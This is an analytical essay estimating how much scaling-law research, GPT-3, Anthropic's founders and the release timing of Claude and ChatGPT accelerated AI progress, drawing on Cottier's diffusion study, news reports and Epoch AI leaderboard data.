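The division by two is needed because the formula uses an idealised minimum, which is half of what an efficient run needs. For GPT-3's budget, this gives 1.3 billion × 240, or about 312 billion parameters, and leaves enough computation for 168 billion tokens. DeepMind's result amounts to about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20 × N into the equation for C gives N = √(C / 120), or about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for the same budget.

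| Division of GPT-3's computation | Parameters | Tokens | Error by DeepMind's formula | Computation a DeepMind-style run needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule | 312 billion | 168 billion | 2.04 | 20% |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 39% |
| DeepMind's rule | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 1.96 | 100% |

The last two columns depend on a formula that is in doubt. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, disputes DeepMind's confidence intervals for it. But DeepMind's direct tests also favor smaller models than OpenAI's rule recommends. For a budget of 10^21 operations, OpenAI's rule recommends 4.68 billion parameters and DeepMind's recommends 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better.

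DeepMind also ran a test at full scale. It had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and it used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Small changes to the training software account for some of the gap.

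Forecasters expected the best score on this test to rise from 57.1% in June 2022 to 63.4% in June 2023. At that pace, Chinchilla's extra 7.6 points equaled about 14 months of progress, with no extra training compute. Scores rose faster than forecast, so the true figure is lower.

### Good reasons to spend, bad advice on how

OpenAI's paper was right that more computation would keep improving language models, but it favored larger models too heavily over more training data. In the two years between it and Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, developers trained models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to OpenAI's paper and the example of GPT-3. These models were larger than necessary, which also made them more expensive to run.

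This makes it hard to estimate how many months the paper saved. Suppose that, without it, OpenAI would have split its computation between model size and training data as DeepMind later recommended. GPT-3 was only as good as a model trained that way with 39% of the computation, so the paper led to a better model only if it persuaded OpenAI to use at least two and a half times as much. It may well have done so, since GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. A rival that would have used the same amount of computation anyway got a worse model by following the paper's rule. If the computation in the largest training runs doubles every six months, a factor of two and a half equals about eight months of growth.

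It is less clear that developers would have divided computation well between model size and data by themselves. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was optimal under OpenAI's rule, which suggests that ordinary practice was closer to DeepMind's. Baidu's measurements would also have misled people less than OpenAI's rule did. If Baidu's 0.69 power is treated as a rule for dividing a budget, which Baidu itself did not do, ten times the computation gives a model 2.6 times as large and 3.9 times the data. DeepMind's rule gives 3.2 times for both, and OpenAI's gives a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times the data.

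According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users now train smaller models on far more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### Where the founders say the idea came from

Amodei traces the idea to Baidu, where he began working on speech recognition in late 2014. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalled that the models kept improving as he made them larger and trained them longer on more data. He did not measure the effect precisely, and he thought it might be specific to speech until he saw the results of OpenAI's GPT-1.

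Published work supports part of this. The Deep Speech 2 team trained a model with a fixed 68 million parameters on varying amounts of speech and found that errors fell along a power law as the data increased. Gregory Diamos, who worked on Deep Speech 2 with Amodei, co-wrote Baidu's 2017 survey, and Rewon Child, who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper. The Baidu and OpenAI papers are therefore not independent discoveries, but Baidu's survey shows that Amodei's former colleagues could develop the idea further after he had left.

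Anthropic's founders and staff usually credit scaling laws to the group that left OpenAI. Nick Joseph, who works on training models at Anthropic, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several founders had done much of the early work on them. He said this work "somewhat led to GPT-3", because predictable returns gave OpenAI the confidence to train a model that was expensive for its time. This modest claim leaves room for other reasons.

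### Removing the company, the paper or the founders

Scaling laws would have arrived on the same date if Anthropic had never existed, and OpenAI went on using them after Anthropic's founders left. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error shortly after training began by fitting a curve to much smaller models, trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Like the MIT group's 2019 formula, the curve had a fixed term for the error that no amount of computation removes.

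 The curve had a fixed term for the error that no amount of computation removes, as the MIT group's formula had in 2019.

Anthropic published scaling results of its own, but they concern training from preferences. Its 2021 paper describes how preference models improve with size, and its April 2022 paper reports the square-root relation for RLHF. Neither result helps a developer decide how large a model to pretrain. Hoffmann and colleagues cited neither paper, though they did cite scaling papers that Kaplan and McCandlish had co-written, including the 2020 one. Anthropic may have privately measured better scaling laws for pretraining, but under its 2023 policy it would generally have kept such results to itself, and they would have sped up only its own work.

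If OpenAI had instead kept the 2020 paper private, its staff would still have known the result and could still have trained GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later. Rivals could have learned from GPT-3 that larger models performed better, and the Baidu and MIT papers would have helped them measure by how much. The paper probably sped them up by a few months. Withholding it would not have kept them from following its bad advice either, since they could have copied GPT-3's ratio of model size to training data.

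The absence of Anthropic's founders would have made the largest difference. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had ten authors, four of whom went on to co-found Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, Tom Brown helped build the software, and Dario Amodei guided the project. The other six included Alec Radford, who had led the work on the first GPT models, so OpenAI might have found the scaling laws without the four founders.

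The published record supports a wide range of delays. The MIT group had a good formula by September 2019, and a company could have tested it on larger models within months. But more than two years passed between Baidu's survey and OpenAI's paper, and nobody else published comparable measurements on large Transformers in that time. Six months to two years seems a fair guess for how much the four founders sped up the technique, through work they did at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

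### Scaling up in order to use human feedback

The founders have also said that safety research was a reason for the scaling. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's recording of a conversation among its co-founders, Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", according to the automatic transcript on Coconote, a note-taking service. He explained that the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, another co-founder, said that Amodei's safety team at OpenAI had also worked on scaling because its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and safety seriously. Amodei agreed.

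These are recollections from people whose company depends on the idea that safety and scaling go together, and "the whole reason" is surely too strong for OpenAI as a whole. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned neither human feedback nor safety when they introduced and discussed their results. But Amodei gave a similar reason at the time, telling a journalist in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. OpenAI's disappointing RLHF prototype of 2017 and its later success with GPT-2 also fit this account.

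If the account is even partly right, estimating the effects of RLHF and scaling separately can mislead. Suppose that the founders' scaling work put the field 30 days ahead and that RLHF itself added 5. If OpenAI would have scaled up its models just as soon for other reasons, removing the safety research would delay the field by 5 days. If the wish to use RLHF was the reason for the 30-day lead, the delay would be the full 35 days. A critic who attributes 35 days to safety research and another 30 to scaling counts the scaling twice. A defender who counts only the 5 days assumes that the wish to use RLHF had no effect on when scaling happened.

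Paul Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work does not settle this, because he treated the training of language models by safety-minded people as a separate and more serious charge than RLHF. Amodei's account, by contrast, makes RLHF part of the motive for that training. Both can be right if OpenAI had enough other reasons to build larger models. Radford was already developing the GPT series, and a company that hoped to build general AI had an obvious interest in a method that improved predictably with more spending. The safety motive therefore likely accounts for only part of the speed-up from the scaling work, though nobody has published an estimate of how large a part.

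## GPT-3 and the timing of rival language models

OpenAI's biggest bet on its scaling laws was GPT-3, which it published in May 2020. Several of the people who built it later co-founded Anthropic. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier tried to estimate how many months GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward. He gives weights and intervals for his main estimates, so readers can redo the calculations with their own judgements. The result is for OpenAI as a whole, not for the future Anthropic founders' share of the work.

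Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict text, used its whole network for every prediction, and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took.

### Estimating how early GPT-3 was

Cottier began with a chart by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, of the computation used to train notable models. He removed GPT-3, extended the trend line, and read off the date at which it reached GPT-3's computation. The date depended heavily on which models he included, so he tried five versions:

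| Models behind the trend line | Growth per year | How early GPT-3 came | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 6.3 times | 17 months | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | 12.6 times | 9 months | 0.2 |
| Models of all kinds, whole deep learning era | – | 33 months | 0.2 |
| Exceptionally large models | 2 times | 22 months | 0.1 |
| Models of all kinds, recent years only | 2.5 times | 75 months | 0.1 |

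The weighted average is 25 months. Cottier weighted this figure at only 30%, because the lines describe a typical notable model, while GPT-3 was among the most expensive of its time.

To correct for this, Cottier looked at how far expensive language models usually sat above the trend line, and found that ten times was common. Google's chatbot Meena, for example, took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations in January 2020, when the line stood near 10^22. He then estimated that the line for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation in late July 2020, which made GPT-3 only two months early. He gave this adjusted trend a weight of 50%.

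The remaining 20% went to a remark by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Together:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier rounded this to 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI had been willing to spend so much on computation before others, especially Google, were.

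### How fragile the eleven months are

The three inputs range from 2 to 25 months, so the choice of method changes the answer more than tenfold. The compute trend has less than a third of the weight but contributes 7.5 of the 10.9 months. One line, which puts GPT-3 75 months early, has 3% of the overall weight and contributes a fifth of the total. Someone who thinks GPT-3 shouldn't be compared with a typical model, and so drops the compute trend entirely, would get about five months.

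The adjusted trend depends just as much on the allowance of ten times. At 6.3 times a year, growing tenfold takes 15 months, which accounts for the whole difference between GPT-3 being 17 months early and 2 months early. An allowance of three times would have made GPT-3 about 10 months early, and an allowance of 14 times would have put it on time. By the same figures, Meena was about 11 times above the line. Google had therefore used a third of GPT-3's computation on one language model four months before OpenAI's paper, so GPT-3 looks like less of a leap in computation than it does from the headline figure.

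The interval is also too narrow. Cottier said so, because he had treated the errors in the compute trend and the adjusted trend as independent, although both use the same data. He also set a margin of ten months either way, which is roughly the standard deviation of the answers from four of the five trend lines. This leaves out the 75-month answer, which he kept in the average. For normally distributed errors, one standard deviation either way covers about 68% of cases, not 90%. He then used the same ten months for the other two inputs, one of which was an offhand comment.

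Averaging also assumes that the errors partly cancel, but 2, 12 and 25 months are competing answers to the same question. Suppose instead that exactly one of them is about right, that each one's weight is the chance that it is, and that each has a 90% margin of ten months either way. The 90% interval then runs from about six months late to 31 months early. GPT-3 was probably early, but this interval is too wide to show by how much.

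A different problem with the researcher's remark is that it was about how far GPT-3 pushed other laboratories, not when people would have expected a model like it. Cottier acknowledged this but used the remark to estimate both, so his two main estimates draw on the same informant.

### Six months at DeepMind and Google

Cottier's other main estimate was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered it. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told him she thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. The big laboratories had also been increasingly interested in such models since 2018, when OpenAI published the original GPT and Google published BERT. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's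 plans.

DeepMind is the better documented case. It trained Gopher over 920 hours in November and December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. According to Fortune (2021), Gopher was significantly more accurate than similar existing models on many tasks, particularly questions about specialised subjects, and about as accurate as them in logic and mathematics.

Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that people on the Gopher project began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". They wanted the models for AI safety research, including using AI to help people supervise AI. Amodei has given a similar reason for scaling at OpenAI. By Irving's account, DeepMind would have built a large language model without GPT-3, though later or perhaps with less money.

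Cottier found other signs that rivals had not been about to publish something similar. The first GPT-3-like model announced after GPT-3 was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, a year later. Such a project could take much less than a year. Meta's took 78 days, including 33 of training. If several companies had already been close in May 2020, at least one would probably have announced a model within six months. Turc thought somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the resources to do it sooner, but she didn't know whether Google would have made it a priority.

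Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computers they needed, and lacked only the conviction that large language models were useful and improved predictably with scale. Later recollections by DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, support this conclusion about DeepMind. In UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), an excerpt from a book by Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis recalled doubting that a system could understand the world from text alone. He had thought it would need to act in the world or a simulation of it, and that a model trained on most of the internet would fall far short of capturing human experience.

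An organisational push matters more when the leader is sceptical, so this is evidence for the upper half of Cottier's interval. But Hassabis was speaking after ChatGPT came out, about views he had held over many years, and DeepMind's staff had started scaling up despite his doubts. We therefore can't use his recollections to date a decision made in 2020.

It is also unclear what provided the push. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype and published no blog post with it. Gwern described "remarkably little interest from researchers" at the time in *Scaling hypothesis*. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their 2020 peak until 11 July, more than six weeks after the paper, and reached the peak later that month. By then OpenAI had let some outside users try the model online, and they were posting the results. Toby Shevlane, whose research Cottier drew on, found that the tweets with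 the most engagement showed GPT-3 writing working software.

DeepMind could have been responding to the paper, to the July demonstrations, or to what its staff had heard informally about OpenAI's work. Cottier could not separate these influences, and Irving did not say which he meant. Gopher's training began in November, late enough to have been a response to any of them. The difference matters for judging how a developer could have avoided hurrying its rivals. Holding back a paper does little if rivals respond to a product, and holding back either one does not stop researchers from changing jobs.

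### Matching a model and being hurried by it

The study's most quotable figures measure something else. Rethink Priorities reported that a better model than GPT-3 existed after 7 months, and that it took 23 months for anybody to replicate GPT-3 deliberately and share the result. The replication was OPT-175B, which Meta released to approved researchers in May 2022. These are replication lags, meaning the time between one developer's model and a rival's equivalent. They can be observed, but they change with the events one measures between:

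| Interval | Gopher | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training to rival's training | 14 months | 27 months |
| GPT-3's publication to rival's training | 7 months | 20 months |
| GPT-3's publication to rival's publication | 18 months | 23 months |

The first row rests on Cottier's guess that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which he held with low confidence.

A speed-up can't be observed, because nobody knows when the rival would have acted without the earlier work. A laboratory that finished its own version of GPT-3 the day after OpenAI's paper would have a lag of one day and a speed-up of zero. A laboratory that took two years, but would never have started without GPT-3, would have a long lag and an even longer speed-up. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that a technique was coming anyway, since the rival may have moved quickly only because somebody had shown how.

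Long lags may also have more to do with money than ideas. Cottier estimated that the computation for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. The difference was partly due to Meta's use of newer chips. Small groups had to wait for prices to fall or for a sponsor. The volunteer group EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3, could not get enough computing power, and published a much smaller model instead.

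The 23-month estimate may be too short. Readers told Cottier that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, despite similar scores on some standard tests. He replied that if he had been starting the project at that point, he probably would not have counted OPT-175B as a successful replication.

Cottier also used the same six months as his estimate of how long anyone else would have taken to reach GPT-3's capabilities if OpenAI had not published. But Gopher took seven months even with the push from GPT-3. If DeepMind was next in line and GPT-3 sped it up by six months, the wait would have been 7 + 6 = 13 months, or 8 to 25 using his interval. It could have been shorter if another company was working on a similar model in secret. Thirteen months is closer to the informant's "about a year" than six is, and it suggests that Cottier underestimated the wait.

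Release dates are also a misleading measure of progress. Under the LessWrong post *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*, one commenter argued that it only makes sense to compare a new model with the expected trend, not with a single earlier model. If DeepMind had published Gopher first, GPT-3 would have looked like a step backwards, even though neither laboratory's work would have changed. Cottier's trend lines avoid this mistake but require choosing a trend.

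### What a delay in publishing buys

Cottier thought OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months sooner. He allowed three months for testing the model and writing the paper, but OpenAI took seven. An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had held the paper back partly out of concern about advanced AI, and added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and announced it a year later in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). Cottier estimated that this was nine months later than necessary.

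By his own figures, a delay of a few months matters a good deal. If GPT-3's publication sped DeepMind up by six months, Gopher would otherwise have arrived in June 2021. If DeepMind also needed seven months to respond, publication in January 2020 would have brought Gopher forward to August 2020, a speed-up of ten months. OpenAI's delay would then have removed four of those ten months. Waiting another six months would have removed the rest, and any longer delay would have had no further effect, since DeepMind would have built Gopher by itself.

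This probably overstates the delay's effect. DeepMind had begun scaling up only in late 2019, so it might not have been ready to respond so quickly to an earlier paper. If the July demonstrations mattered more than the paper, postponing access to the model would have slowed rivals more than postponing publication. Cottier thought that both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but he did not estimate precisely by how much.

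The same OpenAI employee also described a drawback of delay, the strain of waiting while a rival might publish first. Cottier suspected that OpenAI had more time than it feared, since no comparable model appeared for a year, but he was not confident. A laboratory that overestimates how close its rivals are will publish too early, and can then cite their quick responses as evidence that they had been close.

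He also estimated the effect of sharing particular things, some of which OpenAI had kept private:

| What a developer shared or could have shared | Who would gain | Speed-up | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| A large, ready-made dataset | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
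| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI did publish | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |

These are all guesses, but the order is plausible. Code and data help small groups most. A large company can write its own code, but it learns from a rival that the expense is worthwhile. OpenAI published the paper and withheld the model, so it protected what mattered least to the companies most able to compete with it.

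Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models in future. OpenAI soon withheld the size of GPT-4 and most details of its training, which fits his prediction. A developer that discloses less gives its rivals less technical help, but its product launches still show them what is possible.

Hurrying its rivals could also have helped OpenAI. DeepMind followed Gopher with Chinchilla, whose published training rule OpenAI could use too. Cottier estimated that following the rule cut the cost of a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, it may have brought Chinchilla forward too. The whole field would then have gained, and an estimate that counts only how fast rivals caught up would leave out that gain.

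### Using the method elsewhere

Only part of Cottier's method carries over to Anthropic's techniques. Computation can be measured and rises fairly steadily, so he could ask when the trend would have reached GPT-3's level. RLHF and AI feedback have no comparable measure. Forecasts of test scores could serve as a substitute, but they can't show which of several simultaneous improvements came early.

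The rest of the procedure applies to any technique. It starts with an estimate of when people expected the technique, then adjusts for what rivals had already begun and what their staff say changed their plans. For AI feedback, the eight and a half months between Constitutional AI and Google's comparison study are a replication lag, like Gopher's seven months. To match Irving's testimony, someone at OpenAI or Google would have to say when they started work on AI feedback and whether Anthropic's paper changed the schedule. Without that, an estimate for AI feedback is likely to be at least as uncertain as Cottier's 1 to 18 months.

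## Anthropic as a competitor and the release date of ChatGPT

Several people who worked at OpenAI have told reporters that the company rushed to release ChatGPT because it feared a rival would launch a chatbot first, and the later reports name Anthropic as the rival. There is no comparable testimony about AI feedback. If these accounts are right, Anthropic brought ChatGPT's release forward. Citations can't show this kind of influence, because OpenAI was reacting to a possible launch rather than to published research.

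### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a chatbot months before ChatGPT came out, though accounts differ on the date. In its *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Billy Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reported that the company finished training Claude that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. The two accounts may describe different versions, since Anthropic's April 2022 paper already described a chat assistant that the company retrained weekly.

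Perrigo wrote that Amodei held Claude back because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei suspected this was the right decision but called it "not totally clear-cut". In a 2026 podcast interview that NDTV reported, he gave the same reason and said Anthropic felt able to release Claude in March 2023, once somebody else had started the race. He thought "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

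His figure fits the dates if Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. That is uncertain, because a 50-person company might have struggled to attract millions of users or to pay for the computers to serve them. Anthropic also benefits from the story, since many people in AI safety, according to Perrigo, took the decision as a sign that the company put safety before money.

Still, Anthropic did hold back something it could have sold, which was consistent with what it was telling people at the time. One outsider who discussed the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022 understood that Anthropic would build models as strong as anyone's for its research, release only second-best ones, and wait for others to move first.

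### Two weeks in November

In February 2023, The New York Times described ChatGPT's hasty launch. According to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a note by the programmer Simon Willison, the article reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies and was surprised by its success. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported more specifically in The Atlantic that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had caused the rush. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to Tech Policy Press, which interviewed Hao about it.

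Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the most detail. Four people familiar with the matter said some OpenAI employees had been building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models, and that officials had considered launching it in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours about Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

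The evidence that OpenAI hurried is good, since three news organisations reported it over more than three years. The evidence that Anthropic was the reason is fairly good. Two of the three reports name Anthropic, but they rely on anonymous sources and may share some of them. Much less is known about what OpenAI would have done otherwise. March was only a date that officials had considered, and another rival's chatbot could have alarmed them in December or January.

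OpenAI could ship a chatbot in two weeks only because most of the work was already done. Anthropic therefore seems to have affected when ChatGPT launched, but not the development of the technology. OpenAI's staff also had reason to know that Anthropic had built a chat assistant, since two of them had commented on drafts of its April 2022 paper. So it was probably the idea of an imminent release that alarmed Altman, though Anthropic says it did not intend to release first.

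Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Holding back protects nobody if the other player doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it will last. If Anthropic had announced in October 2022 that it would not be the first to launch a chatbot, it might have slowed OpenAI down more than it did by staying silent, though OpenAI might not have trusted the announcement.

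The reports also complicate something Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview, that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration of late 2022. Anthropic didn't launch the product that caused it, but the fear of Anthropic probably affected when OpenAI did. Whether Anthropic delayed the boom or brought it forward depends on what one compares it with:

| What Anthropic does | When the boom in chatbots starts | Difference from what happened |
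|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude after training it | Around the end of summer 2022, if Claude catches on | About 3 months earlier |
| Builds Claude and holds it back | 30 November 2022 | – |
| Never exists, and OpenAI waits for GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 months later |

Amodei gets his "few months" by comparing the first two rows, while his critics compare the last two. Both differences are upper estimates. The last row also assumes that OpenAI would have been the same company if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed. Perrigo reported that seven senior staff left to found Anthropic and that seven more soon followed. They might have helped OpenAI build a chatbot sooner, or argued against releasing it.

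### A guess of three to five months

Holden Karnofsky's June 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* proposed, among other things, a successful AI company that is unusually careful. In the comments, a reader objected that a careful company at the front of the field makes the leader feel threatened, so the leader builds and releases faster. Karnofsky agreed that such a company would speed up the leader, but he thought the effect was small, because many companies were competing and the leader would feel plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did.

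Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. When he claimed that one company makes little difference, he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the research on AI safety, and he had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. He joined Anthropic in 2025. The claim is convenient for someone with those ties, but he also wrote that in mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about the idea of a careful lab, because he feared this kind of acceleration.

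The commenter denied that there were many competitors, saying that in mid-2023 nobody else had released models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that Google had not been a serious competitor for the previous seven months. Without Anthropic, the commenter argued, OpenAI could have waited longer to improve on ChatGPT, and then to add extras to GPT-4 such as plugins, which connect the model to other software. Anthropic had also just begun offering a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens at once, and the commenter expected OpenAI to feel it had to respond with something impressive.

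The commenter also distrusted the general argument that others would have done the same thing anyway. A new competitor can persuade investors that the leader is beatable, which brings in more competitors. Such effects are hard to predict but sometimes visible afterwards, so people who assume that nothing would have changed claim to know too much.

Asked for a number, the commenter guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months. Transformative AI is Karnofsky's term for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The commenter based the guess mostly on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The guess did not include other effects, such as the pressure to buy more computing power.

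Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. The commenter answered that it might bring transformative AI forward by more, because an early release attracts investment, talent and chip orders sooner, and better AI then speeds up AI research. The commenter also thought that ChatGPT had changed the whole industry and so shouldn't be judged as an ordinary product launch.

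Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect a smaller effect. The most important companies were already active before ChatGPT and had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been as impressive, and could have earned as much, even if ChatGPT had not come first. Image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investors. A later ChatGPT would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which makes a delay less valuable to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI.

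He thought the size of the effect depended on how investment responds to AI. If ChatGPT had raised excitement to its limit, and only time then constrained how quickly money and people could arrive, an earlier launch would have brought all three forward. If investment instead follows how capable AI visibly is, ChatGPT's release date mattered little as long as GPT-4's stayed the same. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

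### Putting the dates into a formula

The formula for overall speed-up can put bounds on this disagreement. Suppose that the boom after ChatGPT made AI progress faster by a fraction g, and that without Anthropic the same boom would have started with GPT-4, which came 104 days after ChatGPT. A large g requires the correction for the late starter's faster pace, which earlier examples could ignore:

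overall speed-up = 104 days × g / (1 + g)

| Gain in pace from the boom (g) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days |
| 25% | 21 days |
| 50% | 35 days |
| 100% | 52 days |

The boom would have had to speed up progress about eightfold to bring transformative AI forward by three months, and no speed-up could have brought it forward by five. This supports Karnofsky against the claim that the head start is the least by which transformative AI could have come forward. Compounding widens a lead in capability but doesn't lengthen the lead in time, and a world whose boom starts later also has the research that companies did in the meantime.

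The commenter could still be right if a later boom would have been weaker. Perhaps a chatbot released as part of GPT-4 would have attracted fewer users and investors, or Google would have reacted more calmly. Anthropic might also have drawn in companies that would otherwise have stayed out, which would make its effect last. Even so, this effect would reach the commenter's range only if Anthropic were responsible for nearly all of the 16 weeks in Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT.

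The rest would have to come from GPT-4, and the Reuters account supports Karnofsky's view on that point. If OpenAI was already discussing a March launch alongside GPT-4 before the rumours reached Altman, GPT-4 came out roughly when OpenAI had expected. Anthropic might have influenced the earlier plan, since the rivalry began when its founders left OpenAI in late 2020, but nobody has reported that it did.

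The estimate is smaller if OpenAI might not have waited until March. If there was a 50% chance that it would have waited for GPT-4 and a 50% chance that something else would have prompted a launch within a month, the expected head start is about 67 days. With a gain in pace of 10% to 50%, the overall speed-up would be 6 to 22 days. These probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that the best-documented case of Anthropic hurrying a rival produced a speed-up of weeks at most.

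The commenter had another worry that the formula leaves out. A careful company needs investors and talented staff, and would struggle to attract either if it campaigned to stop AI until somebody proved it safe, so the commenter expected it to resist any rule that would substantially slow the leading companies. Karnofsky replied that large companies in other industries have often supported rules that slowed them down, and that the evidence about AI companies was far from clear. If the commenter is right, Anthropic's largest effect on speed could be through laws that governments never passed, which nobody can date.

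### How quickly models overtake one another

Karnofsky's claim that there were many competitors was doubtful in 2023 and became easier to defend later. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. No model other than GPT-4 has led for as long as 100 days.

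The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That overstates the number of changes between companies, because some models took the lead from others by the same developer, as OpenAI's o1 did from o1-mini.

The time a model spends as the best public model gives a rough upper limit on its direct effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days from June 2024, until o1-mini passed it. If Anthropic had never released Sonnet and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, the best public model would have reached Sonnet's level at most 84 days later. After that, the record of best public models would be unchanged.

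From then until mid-2026, no Anthropic model led the index. Epoch's scores show how close they came:

| Anthropic model | Score | Highest-scoring rival by then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 149.6 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 155.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (the same day) | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) | 156.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 157.9 |
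| Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 161.0 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026) | 161.3 |

The highest score rose 18.6 points in the 16 months from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, a little over one point a month. At that rate, Anthropic was about a week to three months behind the leader, so the highest score on each of these dates would have been the same without it.

The differences are too small to rank the models with confidence. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 points to 160, but in the table it is slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and the margin of error for each of these two models spans about 11 points. Epoch also counts even the smallest increase as a change at the top. If it counted only clear improvements, several of the leads would last longer.

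Developers outside the leading group are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. These gaps measure how long it takes to replicate the leaders' work, which is different from how much that work sped up the field.

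Within the leading group, the index has the same weakness. Suppose two laboratories each plan to release a better model every 14 weeks, and their schedules happen to alternate, so the lead changes every seven weeks. The lead would change just as often if each laboratory would take 28 weeks when left alone but rushed out an improvement seven weeks after the other's release. The release dates would be the same in both cases, but removing one laboratory would leave 14 weeks between leading models in the first case and 28 in the second.

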